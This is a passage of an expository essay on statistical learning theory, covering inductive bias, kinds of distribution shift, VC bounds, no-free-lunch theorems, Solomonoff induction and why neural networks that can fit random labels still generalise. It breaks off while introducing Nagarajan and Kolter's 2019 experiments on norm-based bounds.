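# Inductive biases and the limits of statistical learning theory under distribution shift

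## What is learned, what is guaranteed, and what is distribution shift?

Statistical learning theory is the mathematical study of when a rule that fits known examples will also fit new ones. Its main results give a guarantee to any learner that picks its rule from a sufficiently limited set, provided the new examples come from the same source as the old ones, in the same proportions. In practice, that condition often fails. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of models that predict electricity demand from past usage, temperature and humidity, and that become inaccurate once the climate changes or renewable energy spreads.

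Researchers call such a change a distribution shift. After the shift, the guarantee no longer applies, and a model's behaviour depends on its inductive bias, which is whatever led the learning algorithm to produce one rule rather than another that fitted the examples just as well.

### Learning from a sample

Suppose someone wants a program that tells cats from dogs in photographs. The input, x, is a photograph, which a computer stores as a list of pixel values. The label, y, is "cat" or "dog". A hypothesis, h, is any function that takes a photograph and returns a label. Learning means choosing a hypothesis using photographs with known labels.

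*Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) gives the standard account of this process, which begins with a probability distribution D over inputs. If the photographs come from visitors to one website, D describes how often each photograph turns up there, with tabbies on sofas being common and wet greyhounds rare. The learner receives only a training sample of m labelled photographs, not D or the correct labelling function. The photographs are assumed to be independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), which means that they are all drawn from the same D and that no draw affects another. Independence rules out filling the sample with near-identical frames from a single video.

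A loss function scores each prediction. For cats and dogs the simplest loss is 0 for a correct label and 1 for a wrong one. The risk of a hypothesis, R(h), is its average loss over the whole distribution D, which in this case is the probability that h mislabels a photograph drawn at random. Nobody can compute that number without knowing D. What the learner can compute is the empirical risk, R̂(h), the average loss on the training sample:

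R̂(h) = (number of training photographs that h mislabels) / m

The obvious strategy is to pick the hypothesis with the lowest empirical risk, and the textbook name for it is empirical risk minimisation.

Without any limits, this strategy can fail completely. Isola (2024), in the lecture *NN Generalization*, describes a learner that stores every training photograph with its label and looks up the answer when asked. Suppose it answers "cat" for any photograph it has not stored. Its empirical risk is zero, the lowest possible value. But if half the photographs on the website show dogs and no photograph ever appears twice, the learner mislabels half of all new photographs. The difference between its risk on the distribution and its empirical risk, R(h) − R̂(h), is the generalisation gap, which here is one half. A hypothesis has overfitted when it does much better on its sample than on the distribution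 the sample came from.

A classifier can have a small gap and still be useless. A program that answers "cat" to everything will be wrong on about half of a large sample and on half of the distribution, so its gap is close to zero. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) emphasize this in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*. A designer can use theory to show that a small set of candidates will keep the gap small, but not to identify which small set contains a rule that fits.

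### What a learning guarantee says

To rule out a learner that only memorizes its training data, the designer fixes a hypothesis class H, the set of functions from which the algorithm may choose, before seeing any data. For instance, H might contain all the functions that one neural network can compute as its weights (its adjustable numbers) vary. A typical guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the training sample, every hypothesis in H has a risk within ε of its empirical risk.

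The tolerance ε is needed because a finite sample never reflects D exactly, and the failure probability δ is needed because a sample can be very unrepresentative. If half the website's photographs show cats, five random draws will all show cats one time in 32, and nobody can learn from that sample to tell cats from dogs. With twenty draws, the chance falls below one in a million. Larger samples therefore permit smaller values of ε and δ. How large they must be depends on how rich H is. Theorists often measure this richness by the VC dimension of H, which is the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way.

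For a single hypothesis fixed in advance, the empirical risk on a modest sample is a fair estimate of the true risk, as in an opinion poll. But the learner picks whichever hypothesis scored best on the sample, so the estimate is reliable only if it holds for every candidate at once.

This guarantee is strong in that it holds for any distribution D, and the learner need not know anything about D. But it bounds only the risk over D, the distribution that produced the sample. A bound of 3 per cent on the error for the website's photographs does not limit the error on pictures from a night camera at an animal shelter. Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026), in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, compare being tested on the training distribution to taking an exam that sets only the types of problem the class has already covered. Goyal and Bengio (2020), in *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning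 of Higher-Level Cognition*, say that if the assumption of a common distribution is dropped and not replaced, nothing can be said about the new distribution. Any claim about the new distribution therefore needs an assumption about how it is related to D.

### Inductive bias

Tom Mitchell argued in 1980 that a learner without bias cannot generalise beyond its examples. He used "bias" to mean any basis for choosing between generalisations "other than strict consistency with the instances", as quoted in Gordon and desJardins's survey of the subject.

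A small example shows why Mitchell was right. Suppose a learner has ten photographs, each of a cat or a dog, and sees the labels of seven. The other three can be labelled in 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 ways, so eight functions fit the labels it has seen. Four of them label the eighth photograph a cat and four label it a dog, so consistency alone gives the learner no reason to prefer either answer. Revealing the eighth label does not help with the ninth, because the remaining functions are again evenly divided. Ebtekar and colleagues state the general version. With n possible inputs, k possible labels and m inputs observed, exactly k^(n−m) functions fit the observations, and at each unobserved input they divide equally among the k labels. To predict better than chance, a learner must treat some of those functions differently from others, for a reason that does not come from the data.

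Authors use "inductive bias" in a narrow and a wide sense. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David use it to mean restricting the learner to a class H. Goyal and Bengio use it for any preference or assumption that makes an algorithm prioritise some solutions over others that perform equally well in training. The wide sense, which Mitchell also uses, is the one that suits neural networks, because their biases can come from the architecture, explicit penalties in the training objective, the optimisation method or earlier training on other data. Goyal and Bengio point out that the designer does not always intend the resulting preference.

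Inductive bias in the wide sense can be a hard restriction or a soft preference. A hard restriction excludes some hypotheses, so the learner can't choose them however much data it sees. A soft preference leaves every hypothesis available but makes the learner try some before others, so strong enough evidence can override it. The online textbook ArtInt uses an older pair of terms, language bias and preference bias, for much the same distinction. Its example of preference bias is an algorithm that prefers small decision trees (sequences of yes-or-no questions) to large ones.

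Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, illustrates the contrast with curve fitting. Someone who has to draw a curve through data points could allow only straight lines. That is a hard restriction, and if the true relation bends, the line will miss it however many points arrive. The alternative is to allow polynomials of very high order, with terms in x, x², x³ and so on, and to add a penalty that grows with the order of the term. In one version the learner minimises

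(misfit to the data) + Σ γʲ wⱼ²,  with γ > 1,

where wⱼ is the coefficient of xʲ. With γ = 2, a given coefficient costs sixteen times as much on x⁵ as on x. Points that lie on a straight line then produce a straight line, since the higher terms would add cost and improve nothing. Points that lie on a curve produce a curve, because the better fit is worth the penalty.

The same choice arises with photographs. A convolutional network applies one small pattern detector at every position in the image, so a detector for a cat's ear responds in the same way in the left corner as in the right. The architecture imposes this as a hard restriction. A fully connected network has separate weights for each position and would have to learn to detect ears separately in each corner. Wilson describes a compromise that keeps all the weights of the fully connected network but penalises those that a convolutional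 network would lack, along with any differences between weights that a convolutional network would force to be equal. The penalty biases the network towards treating all positions alike, but the network can still treat them differently where that fits the photographs better. Soft constraints of this kind may well matter more than hard ones in large neural networks. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), a paper on language models and linguistics, argues that the soft constraints within such a network's hypothesis space do more to determine its inductive bias than the hard limits of that space.

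Suppose that every cat on the website sits on a sofa and every dog stands on grass. One hypothesis classifies by the shape of the animal and another by the background. Both have zero empirical risk and zero risk over D, so a larger sample from the same website would never separate them. Bias alone determines which one the learner returns. The difference shows only when somebody submits a picture like the one in the survey by Tamang and colleagues, of a dog in a raincoat against a dark background.

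### Kinds of distribution shift

Test data are in-distribution (ID) when they come from the same joint distribution of inputs and labels as the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) when they do not. The joint distribution combines how often each input occurs, P(x), with how likely each label is for a given input, P(y|x), and either can change without the other.

In a covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes but the correct label for each input stays the same. Suppose 90 per cent of the training photographs show animals by day and 10 per cent by night, and a classifier mislabels 2 per cent of the day photographs and 30 per cent of the night ones. Its risk on the training distribution is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 30 = 4.8 per cent. On a camera that takes 90 per cent of its photographs at night, the same classifier has a risk of 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 30 = 27.2 per cent.

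The labelling rule can also change while the photographs stay the same, which many authors call concept shift. Suppose the people who labelled the training data labelled any picture of both a cat and a dog "cat", and the people who label the test data label it "dog". A classifier that learned the first convention perfectly will be wrong on every such test picture, and it could not have learned the second convention from the training data.

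The names for types of distribution shift are less settled than the ideas, which makes it hard to compare papers. Tamang and colleagues use "semantic shift" for a changed relation between input and label, and include the arrival of a class missing from training, such as a fox shown to a cat-and-dog classifier. "Label shift" is used even less consistently. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) uses it when the proportions of the labels change but each class still looks the same, as when a shelter takes in more cats than before, whereas *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) uses it when the labels change but the distribution of inputs does not, which is close to what others call concept shift.

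Shifts also differ in whether the test inputs could have occurred in training. The support of a distribution is roughly the set of inputs to which it gives positive probability or density. (The exact definition, which Chen and Xia (2026) use in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, includes every point whose surroundings, however small, have positive probability.) In the day-and-night example, all the test pictures lay inside the training support. Night pictures were rare in training, but a large enough sample would have contained many of them. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* gives a different example, in which the training set holds natural photographs of dogs and the test set holds drawings of dogs. If the training distribution gives drawings no probability, no sample from it, however large, will include one.

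People usually classify the drawings as covariate shift because a drawn dog is still a dog, but the training distribution does not contain that fact. Chen and Xia make the point formally. The training distribution determines P(y|x) only up to sets of inputs that have zero probability under it, so the labelling rule can take any values outside the distribution's support without contradicting it. The training data therefore determine no rule for drawings, and someone who has only those data cannot say whether the rule has stayed the same.

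### New combinations, interpolation and extrapolation

Some inputs outside the support are still closely related to what the learner has seen. To describe this relation, researchers break an observation down into factors of variation, which are independently adjustable properties such as shape, size and colour. In *Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain*, Schott, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021) treat an image as the output of a fixed rendering process that takes a value for each factor and draws the corresponding image. Training and test images come from the same process, so the link between factors and image stays the same, and only the factor values that occur are different.

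Images of hearts and squares in different sizes can illustrate three kinds of distribution shift. If the training set has small hearts and large squares, and the test set has large hearts and small squares, the model faces new combinations of familiar shapes and sizes. Handling them correctly is called compositional generalisation. If the training set has small and large hearts and the test set has medium ones, the model must interpolate between familiar sizes. If the training hearts are small and medium and the test hearts are large, it must extrapolate beyond the range seen in training.

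New combinations are hard to avoid because the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of factors. Six factors with ten values each give a million combinations, and no training set will cover every combination of breed, pose, lighting, distance, background and other factors in real photographs of cats and dogs.

"Between" and "beyond" make sense only relative to the factors. A medium heart is halfway between a small one and a large one in size, but not in pixel values, because averaging the images of the small and large hearts gives a small dark heart inside a larger, paler one. A learner that works directly on pixel values may therefore not treat the medium heart as intermediate.

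## Why must a learner restrict its hypotheses?

### Three observations and 288 quintillion functions

Ebtekar and colleagues illustrate the need for bias with a function whose inputs and outputs are the whole numbers from 0 to 18. A learner observes that it returns 4 at 4, 8 at 8 and 11 at 11, and must predict what it returns at 0. Sixteen inputs remain unobserved, so 19¹⁶ functions, or about 288 quintillion, fit the observations. As with the unlabelled photographs, equal numbers of these functions return each possible value at 0.

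Most people would guess that the function is f(x) = x, and would predict 0. But here is a rival:

g(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11), keeping only the remainder after division by 19.

The product is zero at 4, 8 and 11, so g matches f at all three observations. At input 0 it returns 9.

There are only 19² = 361 straight lines, a₁x + a₀, in this arithmetic, and most sets of three points lie on none of them, so a line that fits all three seems significant. The cubic g also belongs to a class of 361 functions, those of the form x³ − 4x² + a₁x + a₀. Within that class, the observations at 4 and 8 leave only g, and the observation at 11 then confirms it, just as it confirms f among the lines. The fit of g seems less significant only if we count g among all 19⁴ = 130,321 polynomials of degree three or less, 19 of which pass through any three given points. A learner restricted to lines does well if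 the truth is f and badly if it is g, and the reverse is true for a learner restricted to the cubic class.

Ebtekar and colleagues admit that they designed the cubic class after looking at the data, which is a fair objection, but they ask what, other than a prior preference for lines, makes the class look tailored to someone who doesn't know its history. Low degree is also not a safe rule in general. The function that rounds x down to a multiple of 10 is easy to describe, but low-degree polynomials fit it very badly.

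Testing on held-out data does not help an unrestricted learner either. Such a learner could pick at random from the functions that fit its training data, test its pick on held-out inputs, and repeat until one passes. The final function is right on the held-out inputs, but it is still a random guess on inputs outside both sets.

### The no-free-lunch theorems

In the 1990s Wolpert and Schaffer used this kind of counting to derive a family of results known as the no-free-lunch theorems. *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) gives a small example in which someone predicts each morning whether breakfast will be tasty. Over three days there are eight possible histories. A prediction rule fixes a guess for every possible past, which gives 2⁷ = 128 rules. Each rule makes no errors in one history, one error in three histories, two errors in three histories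 and three errors in one history. If all eight histories are equally likely, every rule has an expected error rate of one half, including a rule that always bets against the pattern so far.

Wolpert concluded that "all learning algorithms are equivalent" on average. On this view, choosing the algorithm that performed best on held-out data (cross-validation) is no better justified than choosing the one that performed worst.

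Sterkenburg and Grünwald think this conclusion claims too much, because it depends on giving every history the same probability. Under that assumption the past carries no information about the future, so no one can learn. Wolpert's answer was that anyone who prefers another distribution must justify it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that the burden falls on whoever puts a probability distribution over possible worlds in the first place. That seems right, and it defeats the claim that all learners are equivalent. A weaker claim still holds without any such distribution: for any learner whose only input is data, there is a situation in which it does badly and some other learner does well.

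*Absolutely No Free Lunches!* (Belot, 2020) proves results of this weaker kind for learners that predict an endless sequence of 0s and 1s, one digit at a time. Here, a learner succeeds on a sequence if all its predictions are right from some point onwards. Such a sequence consists of a finite opening followed by exactly the digits the learner predicts. There are countably many finite openings, so the learner succeeds on countably many sequences and fails on uncountably many. A second learner that always predicts the opposite digit to the first succeeds on none of the same sequences.

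No learning program is best, even when the sequences to be predicted are limited to those a program could generate. The philosopher Hilary Putnam gave the argument, which Belot quotes. For any learning program, one can construct a sequence by writing down the opposite of the program's prediction at each step. This sequence is computable, and the program is always wrong about it. One can then build a second program that learns this sequence and everything the first could learn.

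### How many examples a finite class needs

A learner therefore has to favour some hypotheses, and the simplest way is to choose from a finite class H. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a monograph on deep learning theory, sets out the two-step proof of the guarantee for such a class.

The proof begins with a single hypothesis h. Each training example is a trial on which h errs with probability R(h). Hoeffding's inequality limits how often the fraction of errors in m trials, R̂(h), strays from that probability:

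P( |R̂(h) − R(h)| ≥ ε ) ≤ 2e^(−2mε²)

With a tolerance ε of 0.05, about 1,060 examples bring the right-hand side down to 1 per cent.

That is enough for one hypothesis, but if each of a million candidates has a 1 per cent chance of a misleading score, some ten thousand of them may mislead. The remedy is the union bound, by which the probability that at least one of several events happens is no more than the sum of their probabilities. Adding up over the class gives

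P( some h in H has |R̂(h) − R(h)| ≥ ε ) ≤ 2|H|e^(−2mε²)

where |H| is the number of hypotheses. To make this at most δ, take logarithms and solve for m:

m ≥ ( ln|H| + ln(2/δ) ) / (2ε²)

With this many examples, the true risk of the hypothesis chosen by empirical risk minimisation is within 2ε of the lowest in the class, with probability at least 1 − δ. This is because the chosen hypothesis's true risk is at most ε above its empirical risk, and its empirical risk is no higher than that of the best hypothesis. The best hypothesis's empirical risk is at most ε above its true risk.

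Now let the inputs be strings of 20 binary digits. There are 2²⁰ of these, or about a million. Let ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01. For a class of 2²⁰ hypotheses, ln|H| is 13.9 and ln(2/δ) is 5.3. Dividing their sum by 0.005 gives about 3,800 examples. Because this number depends on the logarithm of the class size, doubling the class adds only 139 examples.

The class of all Boolean functions of 20 bits has 2 to the power 1,048,576 members, because each of the 1,048,576 possible inputs can have either label. For this class, the formula requires about 145 million examples, or about 139 for each input. A learner with that much data, spread evenly over the inputs, would have seen nearly all of them and could look up their labels.

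The learner needs fewer examples when some hypothesis in H is perfect and the learner returns one that makes no mistakes on the sample. A hypothesis with risk above ε makes no mistakes on m examples with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, which is less than e^(−εm). The union bound then gives m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ))/ε, with ε in place of 2ε² in the denominator. The unrestricted class still needs about fourteen times as many examples as there are inputs.

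| Hypotheses on 20-bit inputs | Examples needed in general | Examples needed if a perfect hypothesis is in the class |
|---|---|---|
| One, fixed in advance | about 1,060 | about 90 |
| 2²⁰ hypotheses | about 3,800 | about 370 |
| All Boolean functions | about 145 million | about 14.5 million |

### Counting labellings instead of hypotheses

The formula gives no finite answer for an infinite class, such as the straight lines that divide a plane in two. But on any finite set of points, most of these lines produce the same labels as many others. Vapnik and Chervonenkis, for whom the VC dimension is named, therefore counted labellings instead of hypotheses.

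The growth function G(m) is the largest number of different labellings that H can produce on any m inputs. H shatters a set of m inputs if it produces all 2^m labellings of that set, and the VC dimension, d, is the size of the largest set H shatters. For example, a threshold hypothesis labels a number 1 if it is at or above some threshold and 0 otherwise. Threshold hypotheses shatter any single number but no pair, because no threshold gives the smaller number a 1 and the larger one a 0, so d = 1. Lines in the plane can shatter three points that form a triangle but can't shatter any four points, so for them d = 3.

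Sauer's lemma turns a finite VC dimension into a limit on the growth function. For m greater than d,

G(m) ≤ C(m,0) + C(m,1) + … + C(m,d) ≤ (em/d)^d

where C(m,i) is the number of ways to choose i items from m. Up to d inputs, the number of labellings can double with each new input. Beyond that it grows only as a power of m. On 100 points, lines in the plane produce at most 166,751 labellings, out of about 10³⁰ that are possible.

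This makes a union bound over labellings feasible, but the risk R(h) depends on the whole distribution, so two hypotheses that agree on the training sample may have different risks. As Zhao explains, the standard proof handles this by introducing a second "ghost" sample of m examples from the same distribution. If the empirical risk of h is far from its true risk, it will probably also be far from the error of h on the ghost sample. So it suffices to compare the errors of h on the two samples, and only the labels that hypotheses give to those 2m inputs matter. By Sauer's lemma, there are at most (2em/d)^d such labellings.

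Because all the examples are i.i.d., each training example could just as easily have landed in the ghost sample. The proof pairs up the two samples and tosses a coin for each pair to decide whether to swap its members. For any one labelling, the probability that the two error rates then differ by more than ε is at most 2e^(−mε²/2). Multiplying by the number of labellings gives

2 (2em/d)^d · e^(−mε²/2)

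The first factor grows as a power of m while the exponential shrinks, so the product goes to zero as the sample grows. If H could produce all 2^(2m) labellings, the count would grow faster than the exponential shrank and the argument would prove nothing. Filling in the remaining steps gives the VC bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, every h in H satisfies

R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + √( K (d ln(m/d) + ln(1/δ)) / m )

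where K is a constant that does not depend on the class or the distribution.

A class of functions can have an infinite VC dimension even with a single adjustable parameter. The functions that return the sign of sin(ax), where a is the parameter, are an example, because a fast enough wave can match any pattern of labels on suitably chosen points. In neural networks, the VC dimension is more closely related to the number of parameters. Zhao shows that a network of on-off units with p weights has a VC dimension of at most on the order of p log p. The generalization bound is therefore uninformative until the number of examples is at least comparable to the number of weights. Many practical networks have far more weights than examples and can fit even randomly assigned labels.

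### Why an infinite VC dimension defeats every learner

A class is learnable, in the distribution-free sense, if there is a learner that, for any ε and δ and given a large enough sample, has risk within ε of the lowest in the class with probability at least 1 − δ. The sample size needed may depend on ε and δ but not on the distribution. *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, 2024) presents the central result, the fundamental theorem of statistical learning. For binary classification, a class is learnable if and only if its VC dimension d is finite, and empirical risk minimisation learns any learnable class. Finite VC dimension is also equivalent to uniform convergence, meaning that all the empirical risks in the class approach the true risks together. The necessary sample size is proportional to (d + ln(1/δ))/ε², up to constants.

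The restriction to binary classification matters. Ebtekar and colleagues point to problems with many labels in which learning is possible although uniform convergence fails.

If a hypothesis class H has infinite VC dimension, no sample size is enough to learn it. For every sample size m, H shatters some set of 2m inputs, meaning that it contains a hypothesis matching each possible labelling of them. We can make these inputs equally likely and label each by tossing a coin. A learner given m examples sees at most m of the inputs, and its prediction on each of the others is wrong with probability one half. These unseen inputs make up at least half the distribution, so the learner's expected risk, averaged over all labellings, is at least one quarter. The expected risk must therefore be at least one quarter for some particular labelling, and for that labelling the risk is at least one eighth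 with probability at least one seventh. Yet H contains a hypothesis that makes no errors on it.

This argument depends on the adversary picking the distribution after the learner has named m. On any one of these finite sets, a learner would eventually see every input and perform perfectly, but nobody could say beforehand how long that would take. Some theorists consider the distribution-free requirement too pessimistic for this reason. Sterkenburg mentions work on guarantees that hold for every distribution but with a learning speed that depends on the distribution.

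### Which small class?

The risk of the learner's choice is the sum of two parts. One is the approximation error, which is the risk of the best hypothesis in H. The other is the estimation error, which is how much worse the learner's choice is than that best hypothesis. A low VC dimension keeps the estimation error small but does not reduce the approximation error.

Ebtekar and colleagues prove that the VC dimension of a class has little to do with its content. They start with a class of cat-and-dog classifiers that contains a good one, mark half of all possible photographs at random, and reverse every classifier's answer on the marked ones. Any two classifiers that differed on a photograph still differ on it, so the altered class produces exactly as many labellings of any set of photographs as the original, and has the same VC dimension and guarantee. But the formerly good classifier is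 now wrong on about half of all photographs, and there is no reason to expect any other classifier in the class to do better.

They prove a similar result for Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of functions can match random labels on typical samples. A familiar bound of this type depends only on how widely the permitted weights are spread, and they could be spread around any point, however far from zero. The bound therefore doesn't favour functions with small weights, though it appears to.

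The usual argument that learning theory vindicates Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer simple hypotheses, has a gap. It says that few hypotheses have short descriptions, so those that do form a small class, and small classes have good guarantees. As Sterkenburg recounts, Judea Pearl pointed out in 1978 that any other set with the same number of hypotheses would have given identical results. Daniel Herrmann later made the same point with an "Anti-Occam" algorithm that draws on small classes of complicated hypotheses and has a parallel guarantee.

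Sterkenburg finds an argument for simplicity in the theory, but it applies to classes of hypotheses and not to single hypotheses. A guarantee requires a class of finite VC dimension, and a lower dimension gives a stronger guarantee. This is a reason to express one's assumptions as a small class where possible, but what one knows about the problem limits how small that class should be. For example, someone with good grounds to think that a relation is curved gains nothing from a tight guarantee about straight lines.

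A soft preference might seem to avoid the choice of class altogether, since it lets the learner keep every function. The arithmetic of the union bound suggests otherwise. Nothing in that bound requires all hypotheses to have an equal share of the failure probability δ. One can give each hypothesis a weight p(h), fixed in advance, so that the weights sum to at most 1, and allot it the share p(h)·δ. Hoeffding's inequality then gives, for all hypotheses at once,

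|R(h) − R̂(h)| ≤ √( (ln(1/p(h)) + ln(2/δ)) / (2m) )

A Boolean function of 20 bits with a weight of 2⁻²⁰ has the same guarantee as a member of a class of 2²⁰ functions, and 3,800 examples are enough. But at most 2²⁰ functions can have a weight that large, and the rest, almost all functions of 20 bits, get weaker guarantees or no useful ones. The learner no longer excludes the true function, but it will find it from a modest sample only if the designer happened to give that function a high weight. Ebtekar and colleagues say that one can provably prevent overfitting or underfitting, but not both.

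### Guarantees relative to a model

Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that a learning algorithm can be justified even if no class is right in general, because most algorithms take the class as an input. Empirical risk minimisation, for example, needs both the data and a class H (which they call a model) to produce a hypothesis. The no-free-lunch theorems apply to the combination of the method with a particular class. One can reasonably expect the method itself to do well only relative to the class it is given.

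By that standard, some methods are provably better than others. Sterkenburg and Grünwald compare empirical risk minimisation with a method that picks the hypothesis with the most errors on the sample. For a finite class H and a sample of size m, the minimiser's expected risk is within √(ln|H|/(2m)) of the best in the class. By the same argument, the maximiser's expected risk is within the same distance of the worst. Similarly, cross-validation converges on the best of the algorithms it compares, while its opposite converges on the worst.

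The 20-bit example shows how this is consistent with a theorem that all algorithms do equally well on average. If the million inputs are equally likely and their labels come from coin tosses, then almost certainly all 2²⁰ hypotheses in a class fixed beforehand have error rates within half a percentage point of 50 per cent. Empirical risk minimisation still finds a hypothesis close to the best in the class, but even the best is barely better than guessing and hardly differs from the worst.

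Sterkenburg and Grünwald acknowledge that the reply defends the methods but not the choice of class. Any reason for trusting a class will rest on earlier inferences with their own assumptions, which soon leads back to Hume's problem of what justifies generalising from experience. The guarantees also depend on the data being i.i.d. Deep learning poses a further difficulty because its practitioners seldom write down a class that expresses their assumptions, which makes it hard to separate the method from the model.

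### Can experience supply the bias?

Past experience does not tell a learner which class to choose, because the counting argument applies again one level up, as Ebtekar and colleagues show. Each past problem becomes a single observation whose value is an entire function. After a learner has solved m problems completely, the next could still be any function, and each function accounts for an equal share of the possible ways to continue the series. In the arithmetic of 19 numbers, a thousand problems whose answers were all straight lines leave 19¹⁹ possibilities for the next one, and lines are not a majority of them.

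Evolution also needs an initial bias to generalize. Ebtekar and colleagues imagine a vast population of creatures, each born with a fixed function that maps every number from 0 to 18 to a number in the same range. Each day brings one input, and a creature survives if its function returns that same number. After inputs 4, 8 and 11, every survivor handles those three correctly. But if the first generation contained every function in equal numbers, only one survivor in 19 will survive a new input on the fourth day, the same rate as chance. Selection can build on a bias in the starting population, but it cannot create one. In nature, the starting population was presumably far from uniform, because simple physical processes produce some functions much more often than others.

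### Solomonoff induction

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff introduced the most ambitious proposal for a starting bias, which is to consider every computer program and give more weight to the shorter ones. In Solomonoff induction, each program predicts the next digit in a sequence, and a program ℓ binary digits long starts with a weight of about 2^(−ℓ). The method takes the weighted average of all the programs' predictions and updates the weights as digits arrive.

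Its guarantee follows in one line. Let ν(x) be the probability that one of the programs gives to a whole sequence x, let w be its weight, and let ξ(x) be the probability that the average gives to x. Since the average includes that program, ξ(x) ≥ w·ν(x). Measure the loss of a predictor by the logarithm, to base 2, of one over the probability it gave to what happened. Then

loss of the average − loss of the program ≤ log₂(1/w) ≈ ℓ

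If a 100-bit program predicts the sequence well, Solomonoff induction's total loss exceeds that program's by at most about 100 bits, however long the sequence is. The data need not be i.i.d. or come from any distribution at all. But the bound is of limited use for distribution shift, because the learner sees the right answer after every prediction. It also limits only the total loss, most of which could fall just when an old pattern gives way to a new one.

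One objection critics have raised is that no computer can carry out the procedure, because no algorithm can determine in general which programs will eventually produce an output. Sterkenburg's chapter *Solomonoff Induction* (2026) traces this difficulty to a conflict that Putnam had already exposed. Ideally, a universal predictor would be computable and would learn every computable pattern, but any computable predictor fails on the computable sequence in which each term is the opposite of its prediction.

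The other objection is that the length of a program depends on the programming language. In a language with a one-letter command for the cubic g, g is simpler than f(x) = x. Ebtekar and colleagues concede this and add that one can describe any prior preference as a preference for short descriptions in some code. *Solomonoff Induction* concludes that there is no universal prior, only priors that express assumptions for which nobody has an absolute justification.

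Ebtekar and colleagues propose to measure a program's length by how many symbols it takes to write given what the learner already has, which they call the learner's information vantage point. For an AI system, this might include the software, files and websites within its reach. They prove that, apart from a fixed constant, a rival can beat this version of Solomonoff induction only to the extent that the rival's code contains information about the data that is missing from the vantage point. This gives a reason to prefer f to g. A program that settles on f after seeing only that 4 goes to 4 is easy to write, but one that settled on g before seeing all three observations would need the equivalent of those observations written into it.

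The argument is persuasive about which predictors people can build, but it doesn't guarantee anything about the world. If the truth were g, the predictor would be wrong, and the theorem implies only that nobody in the same position could reliably have done much better. The theorem also requires the logarithmic loss. When the score is the number of mistakes, Putnam's construction yields a sequence on which the predictor gets every digit wrong, while at least one of the rules "always 0" and "always 1" would get at least half right.

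Even so, the ideal suggests a useful question about shifted data. Image classifiers often distinguish water birds from land birds by the water behind them. Ebtekar and colleagues ask whether Solomonoff induction would do the same, given the same photographs and background information. If it would not, there may be a better general-purpose algorithm. If it would, a better algorithm will not help, and the designer has to supply more information, either as further data or as an explicit assumption about birds. Nobody can settle this by running Solomonoff induction, because it is not computable.

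## If neural networks can fit anything, what guides their choice?

The VC bound holds for any class of neural networks, but for most networks in use it rules nothing out. In *Mathematical Challenges in Deep Learning*, Partovi Nia, Zhang and colleagues (2023) put the VC dimension of a small network, with two hidden layers of 256 units each, at about 4.4 million. When the network is trained on 50,000 of the 60,000 training images in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, their bound on the generalisation gap is 1.185. Theorists call such a bound vacuous, meaning that it excludes nothing, because no gap can exceed 1.

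Adding the other 10,000 images would not change the bound. As long as the sample is smaller than the VC dimension, the bound must cover all 2^m labellings of its m images, and its main term stays at √(2 ln 2), or about 1.18. That term falls below 1 only at around 22 million images. Yet networks of this size, with ordinary training on MNIST, misclassify only a few per cent of new digits. The training and test digits come from the same source, so distribution shift does not explain this failure of the theory.

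### Random labels

The failure would matter less if ordinary training could reach only a small part of what a network can compute. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) tested this in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, using CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. They replaced every label with a random one and left the training settings unchanged. A small version of Inception, a convolutional network, with about 1.65 million weights, still reached 100 per cent accuracy on the training set, but its 9.78 per cent on the test set was no better than guessing. Trained on the true labels, the same network reached 100 per cent on the training set and 85.75 per cent on the test set.

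The two runs share a hypothesis class, an algorithm and an empirical risk of zero, yet the generalisation gap is about 14 percentage points in one and 90 in the other. No quantity that depends only on the class, such as the VC dimension, can explain the difference. Neither can Rademacher complexity, which is close to its maximum for any class that can fit random labels. Uniform stability, which measures how much replacing one training example can change an algorithm's output, fails for a similar reason, because it does not depend on how the labels relate to the images.

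Explicit regularisation (penalties and other devices that designers add to discourage overfitting) does not fully explain why networks that can fit anything still generalise. With random cropping of the images and a penalty on large weights, Inception's test accuracy rose only from 85.75 to 89.05 per cent. Switching off all such devices lowered a larger network's accuracy on ImageNet (about 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 classes) from 77.84 to 59.80 per cent, still far above the 0.1 per cent expected from guessing. The larger network also fitted 95.20 per cent of random ImageNet labels. The convolutional architecture did not prevent memorisation either, since the CIFAR-10 networks fitted even images of pure noise.

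When Zhang and colleagues randomised only some of the labels, the networks still fitted every label, and test error rose gradually as the share of random labels increased. The networks had memorised the wrong labels while still learning from the right ones.

Zhang and colleagues prove that a network with one hidden layer and 2m + d weights can match any labels on m distinct inputs of d numbers each. The hidden layer consists of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which return their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. The first d weights project the inputs onto a line so that no two land on the same point. Each input then gets a hidden unit that switches on just before its point. Setting the units' output weights in order along the line produces the right label at each point without changing the earlier ones. For the 60,000 MNIST training images, which have 784 pixels each, 120,784 weights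 are enough.

### Bounds that grow with the data

Theorists responded by narrowing the class to the hypotheses that training reaches. Many of the new bounds replaced the number of weights with measures of the weights' size, such as their distance from their random starting values. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, asked whether such bounds at least shrink as the sample grows. They trained five-layer networks on MNIST samples of various sizes and stopped each run once the network classified 99 per cent of its training images correctly by a fixed margin.

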